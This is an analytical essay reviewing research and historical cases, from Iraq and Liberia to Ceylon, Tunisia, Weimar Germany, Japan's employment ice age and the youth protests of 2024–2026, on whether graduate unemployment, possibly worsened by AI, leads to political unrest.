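### Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines

Opportunity-cost theory predicts more attacks where unemployment is higher, because jobless people have less to lose. *Do Working Men Rebel?* (Berman, Callen and colleagues, 2010) tested this in three countries with active insurgencies. For Iraq, it matched household surveys from 2004, 2005 and 2007 with military records of attacks on American-led and Iraqi government forces in 104 districts. It did the same for 78 Philippine provinces between 1997 and 2006 and for about 360 Afghan districts in 2008 and 2009. The surveys cover unemployment at all ages.

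Berman and colleagues compared each district with itself over time to control for permanent differences between places, such as ethnic make-up or terrain. When unemployment rose in a district, attacks there fell relative to other districts. In Iraq, a ten-point rise in unemployment went with about 0.07 fewer attacks per 1,000 people per quarter, or roughly 25% of the average of 0.26. The Afghan result is weaker, but across all three countries combined, they firmly reject the idea that attacks rise with unemployment. They found no clear link between unemployment and attacks that killed civilians.

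The result for Afghanistan also depends on the method. Districts with more unemployment had more attacks, but Berman and colleagues compared each district with itself over time and found fewer attacks when unemployment was higher. The pattern across districts apparently reflected lasting differences between them.

Reverse causation cannot explain the result. Fighting destroys jobs, which would make unemployment and attacks rise together, and they did the opposite. Berman and colleagues suggest three other explanations:

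- Informers are cheaper when people are poor, so an army can buy more tips about insurgents with the same money.
- Checkpoints, walls and curfews stop attacks but also keep people from getting to work and goods from getting to market.
- Armed groups fight harder over districts that are doing well because there is more money to extort from them.

To test these explanations, they measured the insurgents' precision, the share of attacks on troops that killed no civilians. It averaged 92% in Iraq. In crowded districts, precision fell as unemployment rose, which suggests that insurgents there were under more pressure and had turned to cruder methods. Either informers or checkpoints could explain that pressure, but the data could not separate their effects.

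The theory could still be right about individuals. A man who loses his job may be more willing to plant a bomb, while his equally poor neighbour becomes more willing to inform on him to the army for money. If informing has the larger effect, attacks fall. Informers and checkpoints have little bearing on a legal march in a European capital, so the evidence from Iraq does not show that unemployment calms rich countries.

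### Giving people work

Experiments come closer to isolating the effect of a job. Blattman and Annan (2016), in *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?*, studied a programme that offered farm training, counselling, and capital such as farm supplies to Liberian ex-fighters who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. The men who received the offer were chosen at random, so the outcomes of those not chosen show what would have happened without it.

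Fourteen months after the programme ended, the men who had accepted were doing more farm work, earning more from it, and spending fewer hours on illegal work. They were also less interested in fighting as mercenaries in a nearby war. Illegal activity fell by 20%, but almost none of the men gave it up completely, according to IZA World of Labor's *Employment and rebellion in conflicted and fragile states*, a review of such programmes. The programme had no effect on their aggression, their ties to former commanders, or their attitudes to violence and democracy.

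A better living changed the men's behavior but not their views. Opportunity-cost theory predicts this, and it does not fit well with the idea that jobs work by removing grievances. Farm training without the capital seems to have done little.

Men who did not receive their capital and were still expecting a cash payment instead cut back the most on illegal and mercenary work. Expected income may therefore deter people from such work more than a benefit they already have, which supports the earlier point about students with good prospects.

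Elsewhere, jobs programmes have raised incomes but achieved little else. The IZA review describes a randomised programme in Uganda that increased young people's earnings and working hours but had no effect on antisocial behaviour. In Burundi, former rebels who received start-up capital became better off, but were no more likely than others to say they preferred civilian life to the war. A programme that added therapy aimed at breaking habits and building self-discipline led to large, lasting falls in crime and violence. The review argues that people join rebellions largely for a cause and for the company of others who believe in it, which a farm job does not provide.

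The largest effect comes from eastern Congo. Between 2014 and 2022, Virunga Energies built three hydropower plants in North Kivu and gave local people nearly 60,000 one-month contracts. *Jobs and violence* (University of Antwerp, 2024), by Marijke Verpoorten and Nik Stoop, compares the chiefdoms that hosted the plants with others among the province's 21, month by month from 2009 to 2022. While the jobs lasted, the host chiefdoms had 3.9 fewer conflict events a month, a 93% reduction from their usual level, and the reduction lasted about 18 months after the work ended. The table separates the results by kind of violence and lists the most remote area, Baswaga and Batangi, on its own.

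| Events per month | All host chiefdoms: usual level | Change during the jobs | Baswaga and Batangi: usual level | Change during the jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence against civilians | 1.84 | −1.56 | 0.47 | −0.49 |
| Battles | 2.01 | −2.04 | 0.43 | +0.76 |
| Riots | 0.36 | −0.33 | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| All | 4.20 | −3.92 | 0.93 | +0.06 |

Some of these estimated declines are too large to be literally true, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size. The estimated fall in battles is larger than their usual number, and the estimated fall in riots in Baswaga and Batangi is 0.21 a month, from a level of 0.04.

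The effect of the jobs is also hard to separate from that of security measures. The project belonged to a national park whose rangers mounted joint operations with the Congolese army against armed groups. In Baswaga and Batangi, battles increased at first, probably because soldiers were clearing rebels from the site. Bwisha, the host chiefdom with the most violence, was also a battleground for the M23 rebels, who were defeated in late 2013 and returned in force in late 2021. Its plant was built between those dates, when the area would have been quieter anyway. Randomised trials of two programmes in the same region found no effect on violence, although the programmes spent less per community.

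### Riots and marches

Joining an insurgency means living as a fighter for months or years, so a paid job can keep people from enlisting. A march or riot may last only an afternoon, so someone with a job can join on a day off without losing pay. Opportunity costs should therefore deter people less from peaceful protest than from civil war, apart from the risk of arrest. This makes findings about armed groups a poor guide to what jobless graduates would do.

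Among studies of young people, *Urban Youth Bulges and Social Disorder* (Urdal and Hoelscher, 2009) is the most relevant to unrest in cities. It covers disorder in 55 large cities in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 2006, from strikes and demonstrations to riots, terrorism and armed conflict. Cities with many men aged 15 to 24 did not generally have more disorder, violent or peaceful. This was also true where young people were more excluded, according to rough measures that included informal work. Disorder was more common where the country lacked democratic institutions, the economy grew slowly, and fewer people had secondary schooling.

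Urdal had earlier found that large youth populations raise the risk of armed conflict. Together with the city study, this suggests that having many young people matters more for wars than for urban unrest. Slow growth might still matter partly because it reduces jobs, and because the city study measures exclusion through proxies, it cannot show that unemployment itself has no effect on unrest.

Azeng and Yogo suggest the opposite, that youth unemployment leads to anti-government demonstrations without bringing down the state. This seems plausible, but it remains a conjecture because they counted wars and coups, not demonstrations.

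### Rich democracies

Most of the conditions that make the studies above persuasive are absent from rich democracies. Few of these countries have an armed group that offers unemployed young people a living, or a government too weak to police its territory, and their citizens can vote a government out. The Liberian experiment therefore provides some evidence about how people respond to better prospects, but very little about the chance of unrest in these countries.

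Northern Ireland is the obvious exception, a part of a rich democracy where political killings continued for decades. Catholics had much worse job prospects than Protestants. In 1971, 17.3% of Catholic men were unemployed, compared with 6.6% of Protestant men, and by 1981 the rates were 30.2% and 12.4%. Cramer describes studies that used a single unemployment rate for everyone and found no link with violence, or found that killings fell as unemployment rose. The political scientist James Honaker estimated the rates separately for each community and found that a change of about 0.25 in the ratio between them went with roughly one more republican killing of civilians every three weeks.

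Gurr's theory of relative deprivation suggests looking at how one group compares with another, but Honaker's figures do not show whether the unemployed did the killing. Employed Catholics may have been just as angry about the discrimination. American payroll records also show a gap, with young workers losing ground in occupations exposed to AI while older workers did not. But young and old people do not live in separate neighbourhoods with separate parties and militias, and many of the older workers are parents of the younger ones.

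Germany has some of the best data on political crime in a country at peace. Its federal criminal police record right-wing offences by state and month. These offences are more common in states and months with higher unemployment, and differences in unemployment account for most of the gap in offences between the eastern and western states. Many of the offences are propaganda crimes, such as displaying a swastika, and a rise in them would not amount to political instability in the sense used here. But the data show that unemployment can affect extremism in a country with generous benefits and free elections.

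Parents' unemployment may affect their children's politics. Using three German surveys, *Does Parental Unemployment Cause Right-Wing Extremism?* finds that young people who grew up with unemployed parents were more hostile to foreigners and more sympathetic to the far right. Its instrument for parental unemployment relies on the large differences in unemployment between East and West Germany before and after reunification. This is questionable because growing up under a communist dictatorship could affect political attitudes in many ways besides through unemployment. The result would also apply only weakly to a freeze on graduate hiring, which has so far spared most people old enough to have teenage children.

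Evidence from Europe suggests that mass unrest is tied more closely to government spending cuts than to the labour market. In *Austerity and Anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth (2020) found that unrest across Europe from 1919 to 2008 increased when governments cut spending and hardly changed when they raised taxes. Weak economies do not explain the link between cuts and unrest, because it remained when Ponticelli and Voth adjusted the budget figures for the business cycle and when they looked only at cuts that governments had chosen to make. The link appeared only in democracies, and was stronger where more people had media that let them communicate with one another.

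The last two findings need caution. In a draft of the same study, *Austerity and anarchy* (Ponticelli and Voth, 2011), democracies and autocracies responded in much the same way and the spread of media made no difference. The link between spending cuts and unrest appears in both versions, so it is much more reliable.

People know whom to protest against when a government cuts spending, but a hiring freeze has a much less obvious target. AI could still cause unrest indirectly. If wages and income-tax receipts fall while more people claim benefits, a government may have to cut spending, and those cuts could lead many people who have never applied for an office job to protest.

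The 2011 draft also reports that governments quickly reversed their budget policies after austerity led to unrest. A government can restore a grant in one budget, but ending a hiring freeze would require thousands of separate firms to change their decisions.

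## What happened when educated young people could not find work

Economists who study the link between unemployment and violence usually count everyone without a job, whatever their schooling. Several countries where many educated people lacked suitable work at the same time provide a closer test of whether disappointed graduates turn to protest or voting. Governments fell in some of these countries, but very little happened in others, including Japan, which is the nearest thing to a precedent for what AI may be doing to graduates.

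### Too many clergymen: Germany before 1848

German universities in the early nineteenth century trained men mostly for the church, the law, government service and teaching, where the number of posts grew slowly. A surplus of graduates built up from the mid-1820s, according to *Enrollment expansion and academic overcrowding* (1982). It hit Protestant theologians hardest, along with law graduates and some aspiring schoolteachers. The historian Lenore O'Boyle argued in 1970 that surplus educated men contributed to the discontent behind the revolutions of 1848, and that England had less trouble because its industry and commerce gave such men other work. Some historians doubt that the surplus was serious outside Germany.

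The dates do not fit well, because the surplus of lawyers had ended by the mid-1830s, more than ten years before the revolutions of 1848, although the surplus of clergymen lasted into the 1840s and eased only in the 1850s. German students did try to start a revolution while jobs were scarce. In April 1833 about fifty insurgents, most of them students, stormed the main guardhouse in Frankfurt. The townspeople did not join in, and soldiers quickly regained control.

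By 1848 far more people had a reason to revolt, because food had run short across much of the Continent in 1845–47 and an industrial slump had followed. *Economic Crises and the European Revolutions of 1848* (Berger and Spoerer, 2001) compared 27 countries and concluded that immediate misery, and the fear of it, did more to trigger the revolutions than radical ideas or long-standing social problems. Students had earlier failed to start a revolution on their own, but educated men helped to lead those of 1848, and most members of the national parliament that Germans elected that year had been to university.

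### Ceylon in 1971

On the night of 5 April 1971, thousands of young people with shotguns and homemade bombs attacked police stations across Ceylon, now Sri Lanka. They belonged to the People's Liberation Front, a Marxist group known by its Sinhala initials, JVP. Most were villagers in their late teens and twenties who had been to secondary school. The country's free schools had expanded much faster than its economy. Surveys from around that time put unemployment at 14% to 19% of all workers, and it was far higher among school leavers.

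Free elections did not prevent an armed uprising in Ceylon. In May 1970, a left-wing coalition backed by the JVP promised a better life and defeated the government in a landslide. Within a year, the JVP had decided that the new government would not keep its promise, and it attacked earlier than planned after police arrested its leader. The rebels' disappointment may have been worse because they had helped the coalition into office. Few workers or peasants joined them. The army, with foreign help, crushed the uprising within weeks and killed several thousand people.

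The ILO sent a team under the British economist Dudley Seers to study the employment problem in Ceylon (now Sri Lanka). Its report, *Matching employment opportunities and expectations* (1971), found that schools had prepared young people for office jobs that the economy did not have. *New light on structural unemployment* (Seers, 1972) treated this as a structural problem that growth alone would not solve. Later economists suggested that young people were acting sensibly when they lived with their parents for years while waiting for government jobs, which were secure and well paid.

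Ceylon's officials also considered what school leavers wanted. In *General Considerations Affecting Policy*, Udagama, then the top official in the education ministry, contrasted young people who entered government service or other "permanent" work with those who stayed at home with "humble employment or none". The options he discussed included national service, farm settlements and lessons about local occupations for younger secondary pupils. In Gurr's terms, such lessons would narrow the gap by lowering expectations instead of raising what people get. They did not bring lasting peace, and the JVP rebelled again in 1987, when the presence of Indian troops on the island was a major grievance. Tens of thousands of people died. The party later gave up violence, and its leader won the 2024 presidential election.

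### Tunisia and Egypt in 2011

The uprisings that ended the dictatorships in Tunisia and Egypt in early 2011 are the usual modern example of what jobless graduates can do. In 2010 Tunisia's unemployment rate was about 30% at ages 15 to 24 and about 23% among university graduates of all ages. In Egypt the youth rate was around a quarter. Education had expanded very fast in both countries. Campante and Chor's *Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution* ranks 146 countries by how much average schooling rose between 1980 and 2010, and eight of the top 20 belong to the Arab League, including Tunisia, Egypt and Libya.

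Education also raised earnings unusually little in Egypt. Egyptians with at least some college who moved to the United States earned more than 13 times as much as similar people who stayed, while those with secondary schooling or less earned 10 times as much. In Jordan, where protests were milder, the less educated gained slightly more from moving than the college-educated. In the 1960s Egypt's government promised every university graduate a public job, but by the 1990s the wait had grown to around a decade, which gave jobless graduates a specific complaint against the state.

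Campante and Chor explain the link to protest in terms of people's education and the pay they lose by protesting. People can use what they learned at school to earn money or to do politics, for example by organising a march. Suppose a slump halves all wages. The pay a graduate loses by protesting for a day falls from $20 to $10, and a labourer's loss falls from $5 to $2.50. Because the graduate's loss falls by more, bad times should draw more of the educated into protest. The effect should be weaker for voting, which takes almost no time.

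They do not deny that people were angry. In an April 2011 poll in Egypt, 28% of respondents said they had joined the protests. Of those, 64% gave low living standards or lack of jobs as their main reason, and 19% gave the lack of democracy. But angry people may stay at home if they would lose too much by protesting, and anger alone does not explain why the educated react more strongly to a weak economy.

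In *The People Want the Fall of the Regime*, Campante and Chor (2014) tested whether people with lower incomes than expected were more willing to demonstrate, boycott, join unofficial strikes or occupy buildings. They used 148 surveys, most of them from the mid-1990s to 2008, covering more than 190,000 people in 84 countries. They predicted each person's place in the national income distribution from schooling, age, sex, marital status and number of children, then measured how far the person's actual place fell below it. Someone predicted to be in the seventh income decile who was actually in the fourth had a shortfall of three.

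A shortfall raised readiness to protest mostly among people with a lot of schooling, and it did not have this effect on signing petitions or discussing politics. In the fullest version of the analysis, a shortfall of two tenths raised readiness to protest by about a fifth of a standard deviation more for a university graduate than for someone who never finished primary school. In the simplest version, the difference was only a twentieth of a standard deviation. Campante and Chor shuffled the shortfalls at random among people in each survey 500 times, and at most 3.4% of the shuffles gave a significant result in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the finding.

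This is the best evidence that disappointed graduates are different, and it held in both the more democratic and the less democratic half of the countries. However, the effect is modest, and the protest score gives half marks to people who say they "might" take part. The result may also reflect radical views, since people who hold them may both protest more and care less about money. Campante and Chor controlled for political position and religiosity, but say they cannot rule out other explanations like this. The result held when they controlled for how dissatisfied people were, which favours opportunity cost over pure grievance as the explanation.

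People under 35 who earned little for their level of education were no more willing to take most forms of political action than older people in the same position. In Tunisia, people aged 15 to 24 made up a smaller share of adults than in 1980, while the share aged 25 to 39 had grown in every country with a major uprising. If AI keeps several graduating classes out of office work, the people most likely to protest may be in their thirties by the time any unrest begins.

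In January 2008, a state-owned phosphate company in Tunisia's Gafsa region announced the results of a recruitment round that people considered rigged, and unemployed graduates and miners' families protested for about six months. The protests did not spread to other regions, and the police suppressed them. In December 2010, a street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after officials confiscated his goods. A false rumour that he was a university graduate spread widely, which Campante and Chor take as a sign of how strongly people felt about graduate unemployment. This time lawyers, trade unions and poor neighbourhoods in the capital joined the protests, and the army would not defend the president. The revolution did not reduce graduate unemployment, which was higher at the end of the decade than at the beginning.

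### Students, the unemployed and the Nazi vote

By 1932 about 30% of German workers had no job. The Nazi Party's share of eligible voters grew from under 3% in December 1924 to 31% in July 1932, but most of the jobless did not vote for Hitler.

*Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008) covers six elections from 1924 to March 1933 in 681 districts. Because the ballot was secret, the researchers had to infer how each group voted from district totals. Suppose a district has 1,000 voters, 500 of them unemployed, and 700 people vote Nazi. Even if the other 500 voters all voted Nazi, at least 200 unemployed people must have too, so the true number is between 200 and 500. A statistical model that compares many districts narrows this range.

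King and colleagues estimate that unemployed people were less likely than the average voter to choose the Nazis. Unemployed people who opposed the government turned mostly to the Communists, or to the Social Democrats in Protestant districts. The Nazis did best among a group the researchers call the working poor, which included shopkeepers, small farmers, self-employed professionals such as lawyers, domestic servants, and people who worked for relatives. The Depression cut their incomes but seldom left them without work, so they had little interest in unemployment benefits. They also disliked Communist plans to take over private property.

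Some of the estimates look too extreme, such as the one that over 90% of self-employed people in Protestant districts with high unemployment voted Nazi in July 1932. King and colleagues warn that they cannot give a definitive answer, because for each table of groups and parties they must estimate 24 independent numbers from 11 known ones. The broad contrast between the unemployed and the working poor is more reliable than any single figure.

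Students, who were not in the workforce that King and colleagues divided into groups, turned to the Nazis early. The party's student league took control of the national student union in the summer of 1931, a year before the party's best result in a free national election. Graduate jobs were scarce, and contemporaries put the number of unemployed graduates in the tens of thousands. But German student politics had been strongly nationalist before the Depression. In 1927, about three-quarters of Prussian students who voted in a ballot chose to keep rules that excluded Jews from their unions. The Depression probably strengthened an existing tendency.

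The roughly 130,000 students made up only about 0.3% of the electorate, so their votes hardly affected the result. They mattered more later, when the Nazi state recruited many young graduates as officials and security officers. Disappointed graduates can matter a great deal to a movement that other people have voted into power. Turchin's fear is closer to this than to a graduate revolt.

Other democracies of the time had slumps without the same result. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, a comparison of several countries, links votes for far-right parties opposed to the political system much more closely to prolonged poor economic performance than to a bad year or two. The voting system also affected how well those parties did.

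### Spain and Greece after 2010

After the debt crisis, youth unemployment in Spain and Greece rose higher than in any other rich democracy in recent decades. In 2013 the rate at ages 15 to 24 was 58% in Greece and 55% in Spain. Most people that age were studying, so only about a fifth of all young Spaniards and a sixth of all young Greeks were unemployed. The unemployed were not all graduates, since many young Spanish men had left school early to work in construction, which then collapsed.

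On 15 May 2011, a week before local elections, tens of thousands of Spaniards marched under the slogan "Real Democracy Now", and some of them then camped in central Madrid. One of the groups behind the march called itself Youth Without Future. Occupations spread to squares in dozens of cities, and polls suggested that several million people took part in some way over the following months. The protests were overwhelmingly peaceful. Protesters opposed spending cuts, bank bailouts, and the two big parties, which they said did not represent them.

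In 2014 a group that included political scientists from a Madrid university, some of them on insecure contracts, founded a left-wing party called Podemos. Podemos and its allies won about 21% of the vote in December 2015. As Turchin's theory would predict, a surplus of graduates had supplied leaders for a new party. They ran for parliament, which was worthwhile because proportional representation gave new parties a realistic chance of winning seats.

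Greek politics changed more violently. Three bank workers died in May 2010 when protesters set fire to their branch in Athens, and rioters burned dozens of buildings in February 2012. Syriza, a left-wing party, rose from under 5% of the vote in 2009 to 36% in January 2015 and formed a government. Golden Dawn, a neo-Nazi party, went from almost nothing to about 7% in 2012.

Youth unemployment alone does not explain the unrest in Greece. In December 2008, when youth unemployment was about 22%, Athens had two weeks of serious riots after a policeman shot a 15-year-old boy. The later unrest followed votes on spending cuts, as Ponticelli and Voth's work on austerity would suggest, and it involved pensioners and civil servants as well as the young. Several hundred thousand Greeks, many of them young and a large share of them graduates, moved abroad during the crisis, which left fewer people to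 protest.

### Where little happened

The Austrian town of Marienthal had a far worse shock, though its unemployed were textile workers, not graduates. *An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932) reports that only 80 of its roughly 1,500 inhabitants still had work. Jahoda and colleagues found that people withdrew from politics. Subscriptions to the main socialist newspaper fell by 60% between 1927 and 1930, even though the unemployed paid a reduced price. Subscriptions to a lighter paper from the same party fell by only 27%, although it cost more than twice as much. The Social Democratic Party lost a third of its members, and only seven of the 37 members of the young socialists' branch were unemployed.

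Voting hardly changed. The Social Democrats won 80% of the vote in 1929 and 79% in 1932, and turnout was about 92% both times, although voting was compulsory. Conflict became more personal. Anonymous letters accusing neighbours of working while claiming benefits rose from 9 in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31, and most of the later accusations were false.

People in Marienthal seem to have stayed calm because they had come to want less. When the researchers asked schoolchildren to list what they would like for Christmas, the Marienthal children's lists were worth 1.50 schillings on average, compared with 4 schillings in neighbouring villages. Lazarsfeld called this resignation, and thought that wanting less kept people from feeling the full force of their poverty. In Gurr's terms, the gap between expectations and reality had closed because expectations had fallen. Lazarsfeld classed 14% of people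 as unbroken, 47% as resigned and 39% as broken, and predicted a psychological and physical collapse, rather than a political one, as benefits ran out. According to *Resiliency or Resignation* (Clavey, 2019), the research suggested that the unemployed were as likely to become reactionary as revolutionary.

Jahoda and colleagues noticed that the town's quiet differed from what was happening in Germany and suggested that it came from everyone in the town sharing the same misfortune. Jobless graduates in London or San Francisco would see people with good jobs every day, so their expectations might not shrink as fast.

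American graduates had a much milder shock in the 1970s. The economist Richard Freeman argued in *The Overeducated American* that the value of a degree had collapsed. Smith and Welch (1978), in a reply with the same title, argued that large cohorts leaving university had crowded the market for new entrants, but that there was no general glut of graduates. On either account young graduates suffered, yet campuses became calmer. The great student protests had come earlier, when jobs were plentiful and the government was drafting young men for Vietnam. Studies reviewed in *Overeducation* found that American men with at least four years more schooling than their jobs required were less happy at work, but no more politically alienated or left-wing than others. This may still be consistent with Campante and Chor, whose theory depends more on spare time than on radical opinions.

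Japan is the most important case. After its property and share bubble burst, large firms kept their existing staff, whom custom and the courts protected, and hired fewer new graduates. The share of university graduates who went straight into jobs fell from about 81% in 1991 to 55% in 2003. Unemployment among people aged 15 to 24 peaked at about 10% in 2003, close to the American rate now. Japanese firms recruit most of their trainees once a year directly from universities, so people who missed their chance often spent years in temporary or part-time work. The Japanese call this period the "employment ice age".

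Japan's ice-age generation did not revolt or form its own party. The Liberal Democrats, who had governed almost continuously since 1955, lost office for less than a year in 1993, largely over corruption, then returned to power and stayed until 2009. Many of the people affected blamed themselves or the bad luck of being born in the wrong year. Some withdrew from society, and many never married.

China's urban youth unemployment rate reached 21.3% in June 2023, as a record 11.6 million students were graduating. The government suspended publication of the figure soon afterwards. Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, estimated that the March rate might have been as high as 46.5%, against an official 19.7%, if it had included young people who were living off their parents and not looking for work. Campante and Chor had warned a decade earlier that China might become less stable if growth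 did not create enough jobs for its graduates. Graduates responded mostly with dark humour. Some posed for photographs lying face down in their gowns, and some called themselves "full-time children", paid by their parents to do chores.

Young Chinese people had shown they could protest. In November 2022, after a fire killed ten people in an apartment block in Ürümqi, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper. Many people blamed pandemic controls for trapping the victims. Police made arrests, but the government dropped most of the controls within weeks. Unlike youth unemployment, lockdowns affected everyone, and the government could end them by changing a policy. Censorship and policing make it hard to know how much discontent there was about jobs in 2023.

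### What the disturbed countries had in common

The table puts the cases side by side.

| Case | Unemployment | Who lacked work | Trigger | Kind of state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German states, 1820s to 1848 | No reliable count | Theology and law graduates waiting for posts | Food shortages, then a slump | Monarchies | Revolution in 1848, defeated by 1849 |
| Ceylon, 1971 | 14–19% overall | Rural secondary-school leavers | Arrest of the JVP's leader | Poor democracy | Armed uprising, crushed in weeks |
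| Tunisia, 2010–11 | About 30% at ages 15–24 | Graduates and less educated young people | A vendor's self-immolation | Dictatorship | President fled |
| Egypt, 2011 | About 25% at ages 15–24 | Young people with secondary or university education | Tunisia's example, police brutality | Dictatorship | President resigned |
| Germany, 1930–33 | About 30% overall | Mostly blue-collar workers | Depression | New democracy | Nazi and Communist votes, then dictatorship |
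| Greece, 2010–15 | 58% at ages 15–24 in 2013 | Young people of all levels of schooling | Spending cuts | Rich democracy | Strikes, some riots, a new governing party |
| Spain, 2011–15 | 55% at ages 15–24 in 2013 | Young people, many of them early school leavers | Spending cuts, bank bailouts | Rich democracy | Peaceful occupations, new parties |
| Marienthal, 1930–32 | Nearly the whole town | Textile workers | None | Democracy | Withdrawal from politics |
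| United States, 1970s | Nearly 14% at ages 20–24 in 1975 | New entrants, including graduates | None | Rich democracy | Campuses grew quieter |
| Japan, 1993–2005 | About 10% at ages 15–24 in 2003 | New graduates | None | Rich democracy | Little protest |
| China, 2023 | 21.3% at ages 16–24, in cities | Graduates and school leavers | None | One-party state | Little open protest |

Unrest followed in about half the cases in the table, but this doesn't show how often it follows in general. Historians usually start with revolutions and look for their causes, so they seldom write about a surplus of graduates that led to nothing. Suppose 40 countries have such a surplus and 4 of them have a revolution, while 160 countries have no surplus and 8 of them have a revolution. The surplus then doubles the risk, from 5% to 10%. But somebody who studied only the 4 countries with both would think a surplus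 always led to revolution, when in 36 of 40 cases it did not. The quiet cases in the table reduce this bias but don't remove it, because people chose to study them for being quiet.

Campante and Chor's comparison of countries is a better guide because they did not choose the countries by outcome. They found 27 that were above the world median both for gains in schooling and for unemployment between 2005 and 2009. Eight were in the Middle East. Thirteen of the other 19 countries changed their chief executive at least once in those five years, but only two of the eight did, and one of those was Iraq under occupation. The 19 averaged 8.3 out of 10 for democracy, and the Middle Eastern countries averaged 1.1. Voters in most of the 19 could remove a leader without an uprising. Kazakhstan was an exception, and Campante and Chor said instability there would not shock them. Crowds stormed government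 buildings there in January 2022 after a jump in fuel prices, and more than 200 people died.

Elections are therefore the clearest difference between the countries where crowds brought down the government and those where they did not. Rich democracies hold elections, but Ceylon shows that elections do not guarantee stability, and Germany shows that voters can use them to end democracy.

The revolts also needed support from people who were not graduates. The Frankfurt students of 1833, the JVP and the Gafsa protesters all acted largely without support from the rest of the country, and all lost. The revolutions of 1848 and 2011 spread when food shortages or police abuse gave other people their own reasons to join. An AI shock that affected only beginners, as it seems to have done so far, would resemble the failed revolts. One that also affected experienced workers, or forced governments to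 cut pensions and services, would be more like what happened in Greece.

Another condition is that jobless graduates often expected the state to employ them. Prussian theologians were waiting for posts in a state church, Ceylonese school leavers for clerical jobs, and Egyptian graduates for the public jobs that the law had once promised them. When they complained about the lack of work, they were therefore also complaining about the government. In Japan, private firms were the employers that stopped hiring, as they mostly are in the American records, and people held the state less responsible.

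Graduates would probably find an AI shock harder to accept quietly than Japan's employment ice age. They can blame the heads of AI companies, whereas Japanese graduates had nobody in particular to blame for the end of the bubble. Japan's hiring freeze also eased after about a decade, as the economy recovered and older workers retired, but one caused by AI might not.

In 2019, when the first ice-age graduates were already in their late forties, the Japanese government announced a plan to move 300,000 people from that generation into regular jobs within three years. The same year, the city of Takarazuka advertised three office jobs for them, and more than 1,800 people applied.

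## Were the youth protests of 2024 to 2026 about jobs or AI?

Since 2024, young protesters have helped bring down the governments of Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar, and have marched in large numbers in Morocco, India and France. Some commentators see these protests as the first signs of a graduate revolt. Lichtenberg links underemployment among recent American graduates to Turchin's theory of elite overproduction, and concludes that the young "have taken the theory into the streets". If they are right, the protests are recent evidence for the third claim in the chain, that a shared grievance leads to protest.

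For each country, it helps to ask whether the protesters demanded jobs, whether they were graduates, and whether they blamed AI. AI was not among the protesters' main complaints in any of the six countries.

| Country | Trigger | Who protested | Jobs among the demands? | Deaths or injuries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, July–August 2024 | Court ruling on quotas for government jobs | University students, then much of the public | Yes, the first demand | Up to 1,400 killed | Prime minister fled |
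| Nepal, September 2025 | Ban on 26 social media platforms | School pupils, students, other young people | No | 76 killed | Prime minister resigned |
| Morocco, from September 2025 | Deaths in a maternity ward | Young people organising online | Yes, one of several | 3 killed | More spending on health and schools |
| Madagascar, September–October 2025 | Water and power cuts | Students, other young people | No | At least 22 killed | Army took power |
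| India, from May 2026 | A judge's remark, then a leaked exam | Students, exam candidates, activists | Not in the manifesto | 178 injured in one march | Education minister resigned |
| France, from September 2026 | Missing teachers, crowded classes | Pupils aged 15 to 17, then students and teachers | No | 930 injured by early October | More university places and grants |

### Bangladesh: graduates and government posts

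Bangladesh's protests best fit the idea of a graduate revolt. In June 2024 its High Court restored a rule that reserved 30% of government jobs for descendants of those who fought for independence in 1971. Other quotas brought the reserved share to 56%. About 400,000 graduates a year were competing for roughly 3,000 civil service places. In July, university students began blocking roads.

The students wanted fairer competition for the existing jobs rather than more jobs. If 56% of 3,000 posts are reserved, 1,320 are open to ordinary applicants, or one for every 303 applicants. On 21 July the Supreme Court cut the reserved share to 7%, which raised the number of open posts to 2,790, or one for every 143. The ruling doubled an ordinary applicant's chances, but more than 99% of applicants would still not get a post.

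By then the quotas were no longer the main issue. Police and the ruling party's student wing had attacked the protesters, and the students demanded justice for the dead and later the resignation of the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina. She fled to India on 5 August as crowds marched on her residence. The UN human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people died between 1 July and 15 August, most of them shot by the security forces. In the election of February 2026 an established opposition party won easily, and a party founded by student leaders took only a handful of seats.

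As in Egypt in 2011, the graduates had hoped to work for the state, so their complaint about jobs, which had nothing to do with AI, was also a complaint about the government.

### Nepal, Morocco and Madagascar: corruption and public services

Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms on 4 September 2025 because they had not registered under new rules. Young Nepalis had been using them to share pictures of "Nepo Kids", politicians' children showing off luxuries in a country where the average income was about $1,400 a year. On 8 September tens of thousands of people gathered in Kathmandu, some of them in school uniform. When protesters tried to enter parliament, police fired live ammunition, and at least 19 people died that day.

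The government lifted the ban the same evening, but the shootings had given people a new reason to protest. The next day crowds burned the parliament building and politicians' homes, and Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned. The army later counted 76 dead: 41 people killed by arson, 22 protesters, 10 prisoners shot while escaping and 3 police officers.

Nepal's protesters campaigned against the ban and corruption, not for jobs, but joblessness was part of the background. Lichtenberg puts youth unemployment at about 21%, and money sent home by Nepalis working abroad is equal to about a third of the country's output. Someone who expects to leave the country for work has an obvious reason to resent a minister's son with a sports car. This is relative deprivation in Gurr's sense, though the grievance is more about how the elite got rich than about a shortage of elite positions.

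Educated young people did help organise Nepal's uprising. A recent science and technology graduate set up the main server on Discord, a chat platform. Its members chose a former chief justice, Sushila Karki, as their candidate for interim prime minister, and she took office within days. In the 2026 election, the party led by Balen Shah, a rapper who had been mayor of Kathmandu, went from 20 seats to 182 out of 275. The uprising changed how Nepalis voted, but turnout fell by nearly three percentage points, to 59%.

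In Morocco the protests began after several women died in the maternity ward of a public hospital in Agadir. A group calling itself GenZ 212 contrasted the state of the hospitals with the new stadiums for the 2030 World Cup. It also demanded work for young people, but put health care and schools first. Unemployment was far higher than in Nepal, at about 36% for ages 15 to 24 and about 19% for graduates, yet the protests were smaller and the government survived. Gendarmes shot three people dead on 1 October 2025, and prosecutors charged more than 2,000 people. The government then raised its planned spending on health and education and promised about 27,000 new public jobs in the two sectors.

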